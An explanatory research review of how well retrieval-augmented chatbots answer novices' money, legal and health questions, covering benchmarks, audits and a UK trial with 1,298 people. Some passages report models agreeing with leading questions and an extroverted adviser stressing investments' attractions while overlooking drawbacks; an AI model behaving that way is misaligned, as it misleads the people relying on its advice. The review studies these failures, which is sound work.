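The table understates progress up to October and overstates it afterwards. Version 2 has harder questions and gives no credit to an answer that misses an essential fact, so Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 51.5% on it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on version 2 and 67.9% on version 2.1, so version 2.1 appears to be easier or more leniently graded. The clearest gain is the fall in the best model's failure rate from about 53% to 36% between the first two versions, if those versions are similar enough to compare.

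Performance also depends heavily on the task. On version 2, the best score was 84.8% for analysing company earnings and 81.8% for general calculations from filings. It was 52.0% for comparisons between companies, which often require adjustments for items in footnotes, and 34.5% for financial modelling. The strongest model met every grading criterion on only 51% or 56% of questions (Vals AI gives both figures).

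A saver's questions would mostly resemble the easier categories, but even on those the best models lost 15% to 20% of the marks. It helps that cheap models now score nearly as well as expensive ones. On version 2.1, Inkling 2 Small scored 67.5% and cost $0.18 per question, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $4.83.

### An answer based on last year's limit

These benchmarks use questions about companies, but novices often want to know about allowances, tax rates and savings limits, many of which change every year. In an invented example, a government has cut the yearly limit on payments into a tax-free savings account from £10,000 to £8,000. A saver who has paid in £5,500 this tax year asks an assistant how much more they can pay in. The search returns last year's official guidance, which has almost the same wording as the current page. The assistant answers that the saver can pay in another £4,500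 and links to that guidance.

| | Assistant's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit for the year** | £10,000 | £8,000 |
| **Already paid in** | £5,500 | £5,500 |
| **Still allowed** | £4,500 | £2,500 |

If the saver pays in £4,500, their total for the year is £10,000, which is £2,000 over the limit. The subtraction is right and the answer is faithful to the page, but it is misgrounded because the page no longer applies.

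The saver might also have forgotten £1,000 that they paid into a similar account at another bank. They could then pay in only £1,500 more, and following the assistant's answer would take them £3,000 over the limit. If $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the two limits and $u$ is the amount the saver didn't mention, then

$$\text{overpayment}=(L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}})+u.$$

Finding the current page would remove only the first part of the error. To catch both parts, the saver would have to check which tax year the linked page covers, whether the limit applies to each account or to all accounts combined, and how much they have paid into all such accounts since the tax year began.

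The outdated limit should be easier to prevent than an outdated medical guideline, because a tax year ends on a date known in advance. An operator can record that date and remove the page from searches afterwards. Operators have less control over public web pages. The British consumer group Which? mentions an upcoming cut to the annual allowance for ISAs, Britain's tax-free savings accounts. Many pages with the old figure will probably stay online after the cut.

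### Chatbots on everyday money questions

There is less evidence on novices using RAG for financial questions than for medical or legal ones. No financial study seems to have had experts annotate passages, as Kim and colleagues did for medicine, or tried to trace each error to its cause, as Magesh and colleagues did for law. The closest evidence comes from tests of general chatbots, which can search the web but don't always do so.

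In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools in September 2025. Its experts graded 228 answers. ChatGPT was the most widely used tool in an accompanying survey but had the second-lowest overall score, at 64%, according to TechRound.

One question contained a deliberate mistake that a real saver could easily make. It asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the allowance was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to pay in £5,000 too much.

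In a later test, in 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 common questions about personal finance. Experts marked the accuracy of each answer out of 20, and average marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. An accuracy mark of 67% doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. The tools did best on topics whose answers were easy to find online, such as how to pay off debt.

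Many of the wrong answers were out of date or applied to another country. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention Britain, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on that answer might fail to declare a condition and discover the mistake only when making a claim.

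Google reasonably objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI replied that its own tests of ChatGPT with search enabled gave different results. Some of the errors may therefore have come from answers given without search, which would not be evidence against retrieval. But searching the web can also introduce outdated figures. When a Which? writer looked for the best savings account, ChatGPT drew on websites where the rates may have been out of date. It also gave different answers from different sources when asked the same question on several occasions.

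### Accurate but unsuitable advice

Some answers that Which? criticised were harmful but not necessarily false. Laughlin reports that when testers asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees, although the tax authority offers a free tool. When testers asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot showed a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash, often for less than they would sell for on the open market.

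Financial advice is suitable if it fits the person's aims, how soon they need the money and how large a loss they could bear. Suppose a saver with £10,000 asks which investments have grown fastest over the past 20 years. The assistant answers that shares have grown faster than cash, and cites a reliable source. If the saver needs the money for a house deposit next spring, a 20% fall in share prices would leave them with £8,000. Buying shares would be a poor choice for this saver, even though the answer could be correct and fully grounded.

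Retrieval can't solve this problem because the saver's plans aren't in the collection. The assistant has to ask about them, just as it has to ask about the warfarin patient's stomach ulcer. In the 2026 Which? test, all five tools asked about salary when testers wanted to know how much they could borrow for a mortgage, but Gemini and Google's AI Overviews did not initially ask about the deposit.

Asking users about their circumstances helps only if they can answer accurately and the system interprets their answers correctly. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university and kept valid data from 60. Each participant played an imaginary investor based on a written description. An AI adviser built on Llama-3.1-8B interviewed them to identify three investment preferences, such as a wish for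 regular dividends. Participants then discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them by how much they would like to invest in each. The researchers gave the adviser share prices, a business summary and a recent earnings call for each company, so it did not need to search for relevant documents.

The interviews captured 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For the investor willing to take risks, the figure was 53%, about the same as guessing. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the adviser sometimes recorded a preference that contradicted what the participant had said.

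To judge the participants' choices, Takayanagi and colleagues compared their rankings with an expert's using Spearman's rank correlation. For four companies without ties, this is

$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum d^2}{10},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and swapping only the top two companies gives 0.8.

| Adviser | Average correlation with the expert |
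|---|---|
| Did not use the investor's preferences | 0.11 |
| Used them, all participants | 0.31 |
| Used them, and the interview had captured most of them | 0.48 |
| Used them, but the interview had missed most of them | −0.23 |

A personalised adviser led to significantly better choices than the impersonal one only when the interview had gone well. When it had gone badly, participants tended to prefer the companies that suited their investor least. The interview may not fully explain this difference, because participants who understood finance better may have both described their preferences more clearly and ranked the companies better. The study also had no group that chose without an adviser, so it can't show whether an adviser was better than no help, and participants were not investing their own money.

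Participants barely noticed the difference in quality. On a seven-point scale, they gave the personalised and impersonal advisers the same average score for knowledge of the stocks (5.69). Only one of the seven ratings, for providing the necessary financial knowledge, was significantly higher for the personalised adviser (5.97 compared with 5.52).

A second experiment compared two personalised advisers, one extroverted in manner and one conscientious. Participants' rankings were closer to the expert's with the conscientious adviser (0.26 compared with 0.12), though with only 31 people that gap could be due to chance. But participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser again. It used more positive language and tended to emphasise an investment's attractions while overlooking serious drawbacks. An adviser can do this without stating anything false, so checking each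 claim against its source wouldn't reveal the problem.

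## How much grounding lowers error rates

To measure what retrieval contributes, researchers need to give the same model the same questions with and without it. Few tests of commercial products do this. Medicine has the most controlled comparisons, and on average they show that retrieval reduces errors but does not remove most of them.

### The average effect in medicine

*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one average, in which retrieval multiplied a model's odds of success on clinical tasks by 1.35. The plausible range for that average (the 95% confidence interval) was 1.19 to 1.53.

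An odds ratio of 1.35 doesn't mean 35% more correct answers. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model that is right 70% of the time has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 3.15, which corresponds to being right 76% of the time. In general, if a model is right with probability $p_0$ without retrieval, the probability with retrieval is

$$p_1=\frac{1.35\,p_0}{1-p_0+1.35\,p_0}.$$

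| Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval (range) | Errors removed per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% (54–60%) | 7 |
| 70% | 76% (74–78%) | 6 |
| 90% | 92% (91–93%) | 2 |

Retrieval would therefore remove about a fifth of the errors at a baseline accuracy of 70% and about a quarter at 90%. These estimates are rough because the meta-analysis combined different clinical tasks and the formula assumes that strong and weak models benefit by the same ratio.

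The range in brackets shows how precisely the researchers could estimate the average. It doesn't show how much the individual studies differed, so the average can be well above 1 even if retrieval did harm in some of them. Li and Zhu provide a good example of how an average can mislead. They tested GPT-4o on five sets of medical questions, with these percentages correct:

| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
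|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (findings of research papers) | 57.2 | 78.3 | +21.1 |
| MedQA (US medical exam) | 86.5 | 89.3 | +2.8 |
| BioASQ (yes-or-no research questions) | 88.1 | 90.5 | +2.4 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam) | 76.2 | 75.8 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Med (medical exam) | 93.1 | 92.5 | −0.6 |

The average gain is five points, but more than four-fifths of it comes from PubMedQA, where each question is about a particular paper that the search could reliably find. The average gain on the other four tests is about one point. Taken alone, GPT-4o's two declines are small enough to be noise, but six of the eight models in the study did slightly worse on MMLU-Med with retrieval.

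Other comparisons vary even more. Sivakumar and colleagues asked three small models 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care, such as who should have a screening test. Retrieval raised accuracy from 35% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 69% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 50% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. Conventional retrieval made errors more likely for GPT-5.4 in Kim and colleagues' study, where the results work out to an odds ratio of 0.84.

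A second meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 15 studies. Models with added tools named the right disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models working alone. The first group also included agents and models with extra training, so the difference can't be attributed to retrieval alone. Chance explained almost none of the wide variation in results, so neither average is a good prediction for any particular system.

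### Legal tools compared with ChatGPT and lawyers

The most useful recent comparison in law is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Law firms wrote the questions and model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

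Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, the legal tools averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawSites. These are average marks on a scale from 0 to 3, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right.

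The lawyers could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI, including ordinary legal databases. They came from a firm that does such research for clients and had two weeks to finish. Some of their lower marks came from short answers that left out parts of the reference answer. They also received fewer zeros than the AI products, and for accuracy a zero meant a wrong answer or no answer. A client might reasonably prefer brief, correct answers to longer ones that usually score well but are sometimes completely wrong.

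ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the test compared retrieval from legal databases with retrieval from the open web and can't show how much retrieval itself contributed. The legal databases helped with citations, where the legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. But ChatGPT's citations were better on questions that needed the latest information.

Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's score did not fall. When Vals AI asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance, the legal tools found either no such laws or only some of them. ChatGPT found two of the three states but cited only an article. The third state, Colorado, had just repealed its law.

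Each question also specified which law to search, for instance "Search California primary law to answer this question", which a novice probably couldn't do. Even so, the AI products had trouble with a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". Some thought it was about real estate, while the lawyers recognised that it was about selling securities and got full marks.

The main objection to the study is that the market leaders are missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, so the results don't show that the products in the 2024 Stanford-led test have improved. According to LawSites, vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, which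 probably makes the published results look better than the market as a whole. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The responses date from July 2025.

### Audits of health answers

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit of health answers that the public sees. In September 2026, the team put 3,611 health questions to Google and collected its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors have listed what a good answer to each question should contain and which errors it should avoid. Google produced a summary for 96.4% of the questions.

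Software checked whether the cited pages supported the statements, and GPT-4.1 graded the summaries against the doctors' lists. The same set of summaries produced very different error rates:

| What counted as a failure | Number checked | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A cited statement that its source did not support | 12,175 statements | 43.3% |
| A specific wrong or harmful claim that doctors had listed | 2,065 summaries | 22.2% |
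| Any factual error, under a general check | 861 summaries | 6.6% |
| No suitably urgent referral in an emergency | 413 summaries | 5.1% |

The first figure is corrected because the software was stricter than human checkers, and its plausible range is wide (31% to 55%). One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

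The general check missed many errors that the specific lists caught. Of the summaries that passed it, 28% still contained a claim that doctors had warned against. One was a recommendation to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

Omissions were more common than false statements. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and 89% of the points they lost were for missing content. They earned 21.6% for completeness, partly because the doctors had written the lists for chatbot answers, which were longer than the summaries.

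There was almost no correlation (0.01) between how well a summary's sources supported it and how well it scored for accuracy and completeness. Summaries without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as those with them (39.2%). Gemini, which wrote the summaries, may have drawn much of the content from its training and added sources afterwards, as van Dort and Heuss's work on citations would suggest. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no answers from the same model without retrieval.

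Other audits cover narrower subjects or different products:

- **Pregnancy and baby care.** *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real searches. In 33% of cases the AI Overview was inconsistent with the featured snippet, an extract from a web page that Google displays on the same results page.
- **Everyday health questions.** Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, had 34 people at a university put 212 questions to four chatbots in autumn 2024. Doctors judged 76.2% of the answers valid.
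- **Common medical myths and concerns.** CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on a test of five chatbots in February 2025, with ten questions on each of five subjects, including cancer, vaccines and nutrition.
- **Testicular cancer.** *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%, though with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.
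- **Long COVID.** *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) compared a new chatbot with OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that answers from medical literature. Of OpenEvidence's 50 answers, three (6%) received the lowest possible mark on at least one scale.

Most of the chatbot studies cover general products, which may or may not have searched before answering. The clearest evidence for a specialised retrieval tool is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which experts preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy and the quality of sources. But these preferences don't show how often each tool was wrong, and OpenEvidence differs from those models in more than its use of retrieval.

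### Why the rates can't be ranked

These figures are defined in ways that make it a mistake to rank them and conclude that OpenEvidence is about seven times as reliable as Google.

| Product and questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, long COVID | Lowest mark on any of three scales | 6% |
| ChatGPT, testicular cancer (2026) | Answer not fully accurate | 7% |
| AI Overviews, general searches | Claim not supported by its source | 11% |
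| Four chatbots, everyday health | Doctor rated validity below "average" | 24% |
| AI Overviews, health | Cited statement not supported by its source | 43% |
| Five chatbots, medical myths and concerns | Answer "somewhat" or "highly" problematic | About 50% |

The third row comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which Petrova (2026) reports on in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. Its rate is about a quarter of the fifth row's, although both rows measure nearly the same thing in the same product and year. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to simpler questions and partly to a different checker, since the general study used a reasoning model to judge support.

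Their data allow a rough estimate of each effect. Before the correction, the software rated 47% of statements as supported in their test, compared with 67% in an earlier test of AI Overviews that used other questions. The change in questions probably accounts for much of this 20-point gap, though the product may also have changed between the tests. On a sample of 100 statements from the health summaries, human checkers rated 67% as supported and the software rated 54%, a 13-point difference due only to the change of checker.

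The choice of questions can also affect the error rate. Mingole and colleagues ran their study as a competition and offered $1,000 for the submissions that doctors rated most harmful, so some participants had a reason to look for questions that the chatbots would answer badly. Only one doctor graded each answer. The 50% figure in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) combines mild and serious faults. The OpenEvidence figure counts only the worst possible marks from GPT-4o, so it excludes answers with mediocre marks for accuracy, which several of the other studies would count as errors.

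Error rates are also harder to compare when they were measured at different times. In the testicular cancer study, four of the eight inaccurate answers from 2024 were fully accurate two years later. Companies also fix individual answers. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google removed its summaries for two searches about normal liver test results after the Guardian found misleading information in AI Overviews. Repeating those two searches would show no error, although similar searches might still produce one.

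Ying Wu and co-authors (2026) reviewed how studies evaluate retrieval in health care and concluded that the variety of methods limits comparison. None of these audits measures harm to patients. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that outsiders currently can't measure this harm, because when an answer hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's platform.

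### Whether stronger models still need retrieval

Retrieval may matter less as models improve, because a strong model already knows most of what a curated collection contains. Kim and colleagues' results support this, since the two strongest of their nine models gained nothing even from an improved search. Retrieval also did not prevent some of the most serious errors. When clinicians reviewed 40 real dermatology cases, the systems missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether they used no retrieval, conventional retrieval or the improved version.

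In Vals AI's study, ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised legal tools. This suggests that a capable model with web search may not need a curated legal collection to get the answer right, though it may still need one to cite the right authority.

There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that some facts are too new or too local to be in any model's training data, however capable the model is. GPT-4o's large gain on PubMedQA came from questions about particular papers, and supplying revised guidelines raised scores by 15 percentage points in Bergamaschi and colleagues' test of changed advice.

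These findings are compatible, because most medical benchmarks test established knowledge instead of new or local facts. Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many of the users' questions turn on facts that the model lacks. Suppose that share is $s$, that retrieval adds 15 points on those questions, and that it costs 2.6 points on all the others, as it cost GPT-5.4 on the medical benchmarks. Retrieval improves overall accuracy if

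$$15\,s>2.6\,(1-s),$$

which is true when $s$ is above about 15%. If the search found the right document only half the time and did no harm otherwise, the gain would be 7.5 points and the threshold would rise to about 26%. With Kim and colleagues' improved search, which cost GPT-5.4 only one point, the original threshold would fall to about 6%. The gains and losses come from different models and tests, and Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the right guideline themselves, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

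How much retrieval helps seems to depend on the field. The answer to whether poison ivy is contagious has been stable for decades, and a strong model can probably give it without retrieval. Answers about savings limits or filing deadlines depend much more often on the current year and the user's location, so retrieval is likely to remain worthwhile for them.

A system could in principle search only when necessary. Kim and colleagues consider this promising but note that it is still hard to determine when outside evidence will help a particular model. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong figure for this year's limit would skip the search that could have corrected it.

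GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models. Irrelevant passages may mislead the newest ones less, which would make retrieval less harmful, or they may answer more questions correctly without retrieval, which would leave less room for it to help. Researchers would have to run the newest models with and without retrieval on the same questions to see which effect is larger.

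## What novices ask and what they take away

Most of the tests described so far give a system a complete question and score the answer. A novice has to decide what to ask and then what to do with the answer. Even a system that answers complete questions correctly can lead to a bad decision if the novice leaves out a crucial fact or draws the wrong conclusion from a correct answer.

### Missing facts and leading questions

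Suppose the warfarin patient has heard that food protects the stomach and types, "Can I take ibuprofen if I have it with food?" The patient doesn't mention warfarin and assumes that an upset stomach is the main danger. The search would return passages about ibuprofen and food. The model could answer that taking it with food may reduce stomach upset, which would be faithful to the passages but dangerous for this patient. The question also invites a yes or no, so little in it would prompt the model to mention other medicines.

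*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed a large set of health conversations with chatbots and found that real users, too, may leave out context without meaning to. They also ask leading questions, which can make the model more likely to agree with them.

A pharmacist would respond to a poor question by asking clarifying questions, but chatbots often don't. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people in the United States brought their own health questions to two chatbots. The ordinary one asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. The other, which the researchers designed to seek context, asked at least one clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies.

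Models also tend to leave mistaken beliefs uncorrected. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested models on 585 patient questions, each based on a false idea about cancer, and no model fully corrected the false idea in more than 30% of them. The researchers designed the questions to be difficult, so models would probably correct more of the mistakes that patients typically make. Legal research tools did much better on false premises, but many of those premises were absurd, whereas the cancer questions came from common myths.

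More recently, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found the same weakness. Models accepted a condition that the researchers had made up, and changed their diagnosis when a simulated patient blamed an unrelated organ. The researchers had turned off the models' thinking modes, which might have helped them notice the mistake. Earlier research cited in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that mentioning reassurance from family or friends can also lead a model to recommend less urgent care.

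### A trial with 1,298 people

These tests measure only the model's answers. The most direct evidence on people's decisions comes from a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two of ten everyday scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice.

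Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best option for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema that could be caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

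The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often that of the National Health Service (NHS). The researchers included Command R+ because it searches the internet before answering, so one group was using retrieval-augmented generation.

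| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer when given the full scenario** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **Model's replies in conversation with a participant** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| **Participant's final answer** | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

Bean and colleagues give 34.5% as an upper limit for all three chatbot groups, but the other results allow a rough estimate for Command R+. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of responses, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups combined. The combined odds were therefore about

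$$\frac{0.47/0.53}{1.76}\approx 0.50,$$

which corresponds to a share of about 33.5%. If neither of the other two groups exceeded 34.5%, the share for Command R+ must have been at least about 30%.

Most of the drop in success rate came after Command R+ had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbot mentioned one about 18 percentage points less often when it had to rely on what participants told it, and the rate fell by at least another 38 points between the conversations and the participants' answers. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, participants named a relevant condition after fewer than half of the conversations that had included one.

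One reason may be that the chatbots mixed the relevant conditions in with others. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were on the lists, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Some people may also have discounted the advice because it came from a chatbot. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines or health websites.

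Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two models. Its web search may have helped, but the margins of error overlap and the models differ in many other ways.

The control group named relevant conditions significantly more often than each chatbot group. It was also more likely to name the most serious conditions, which the doctors had listed separately. But it did not differ significantly from any chatbot group in its choice of care. Across all groups, participants chose the best option 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough. Command R+ had chosen the best option 55.5% of the time when given the full scenario without a participant.

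Choosing the right care matters more than naming the condition because that choice determines whether a patient gets treatment in time. People chose no better or worse with the chatbots than with the sources they would otherwise have used.

### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out why, the researchers read 30 randomly selected transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details could have suggested gallstones.

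The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail.

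Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the replies they could get. Others handled the chatbot well. One corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and another withheld a piece of information and later used it to check the model's suggestions. A doctor might do something similar when weighing a diagnosis, but it requires some idea of which facts distinguish one condition from another.

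### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models on exam questions, so Bean and colleagues scored the same three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition with that model's help. In several cases, the model scored above 80%, but fewer than 20% of participants named a relevant condition.

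The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they were a poor guide even to which model would help people most. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language and lists the possible answers, so it doesn't test whether a model can get those facts from someone who doesn't know they matter.

Simulated patients did much better than the real participants, and their results varied much less. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who talked to each model and then answered the same two questions as the participants. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best care 57.3% of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

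The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. With Command R+, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario for their choice of care, real participants scored only about 2 points higher, and the margin of error was wide enough that the true relationship could be zero. The researchers found no relationship for naming conditions with any of the models. GPT-4o probably still draws on its medical training when told not to, so it may mention the telling symptom without prompting and recognise the right diagnosis when the other model suggests it.

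The same caution applies to the medical benchmarks on which Kim and colleagues compared nine models with and without retrieval. The scores measure how well a system answers a complete question, so a gain of a few points might not help someone who leaves out the main symptom.

### Limits of the trial and evidence from newer systems

The trial can't show whether retrieval itself helped or harmed, because no group used Command R+ with its search turned off. Command R+ also searched the open web, and it might have made better suggestions if it had searched a curated collection of guidelines instead. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

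The participants were paid £2.25 to work through invented cases. Someone in real pain might describe it better and ask more questions, or might panic. The Decoder adds that the researchers connected to the models directly, without the background instructions that products such as ChatGPT use to guide a conversation.

Newer studies suggest that a chatbot can recover much of what people leave out by interviewing them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. The users described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four were set up to draw out more information before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that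 the user later reported getting from a clinician.

The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions from medical training and 72.1% with questions the model chose, a difference that could be due to chance. Independent doctors given the same transcripts were significantly less accurate than the chatbot, but they couldn't ask the patient questions.

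But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. In the UK trial, most of the loss occurred after the model made its suggestions, and a better interview wouldn't necessarily help with that.

There is also some evidence that AI can improve patients' decisions. Cheng (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of a platform on which patients assess their own symptoms. After using it, patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health care. The study looked at how patients' intentions changed after they used the platform, so we can't tell whether a search engine would have changed them just as much.

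In another study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and because doctors supervised, it can't show how patients would manage alone.

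None of these studies repeats the UK trial with a current model. The closest is a Chinese trial with a planned 6,360 participants, which finished in July 2025. It randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a search engine and asked for their diagnosis and choice of care before and after using it. The registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025) describes the design but gives no results.

### Accurate answers that mislead

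In the UK trial, people often failed to use correct suggestions. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that people can also be misled by answers they understand. They say a system can give a patient a false impression even if it takes every sentence from a reputable source.

A doctor who hears "What are the complications of this operation?" will usually infer that the patient is deciding whether to have it, and will mention how rare the complications are and what the operation could achieve. Retrieval systems tend to answer the literal question, accepting its premise and selecting facts that fit it from documents whose main point may have been different. Because the answer cites good sources, the patient may mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

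Wong and colleagues tested this by running 178 searches on Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, some of them about 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. When the search was just the name of the diagnosis, both products' answers always mentioned the controversy. When the search was for its symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists, only 56% of AI Overviews' answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned the controversy.

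The other searches concerned 28 medical procedures. The researchers asked both products why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the cited pages using Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pages cited in the two answers, this is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{\text{pages in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{pages in } A \text{ or } B \text{ or both}}.$$

If two answers each cited seven pages and shared two, they would score 2/12, or 0.17. The average score was 0.16 for AI Overviews and 0.31 for Perplexity. Patients facing the same operation could therefore read mostly different evidence depending on whether they were worried or hopeful.

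For searches about a procedure's complications, AI Overviews gave any figures on how often they occur only 4% of the time, and Perplexity 5%. AI Overviews mentioned the procedure's benefits for 6% of these searches, and Perplexity for 10%. Even an accurate list of complications, given without rates or benefits, can frighten someone out of an operation they need.

The clearest example of lost context came from a search on whether to have a double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts, for cancer. The answer stated that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as to avoid the possibility of cancer returning. The cited source included that statement, but it also explained that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. The answer's sentence would pass a check of whether the source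 supports it, yet a patient could easily conclude from it that removing both breasts is the safer choice.

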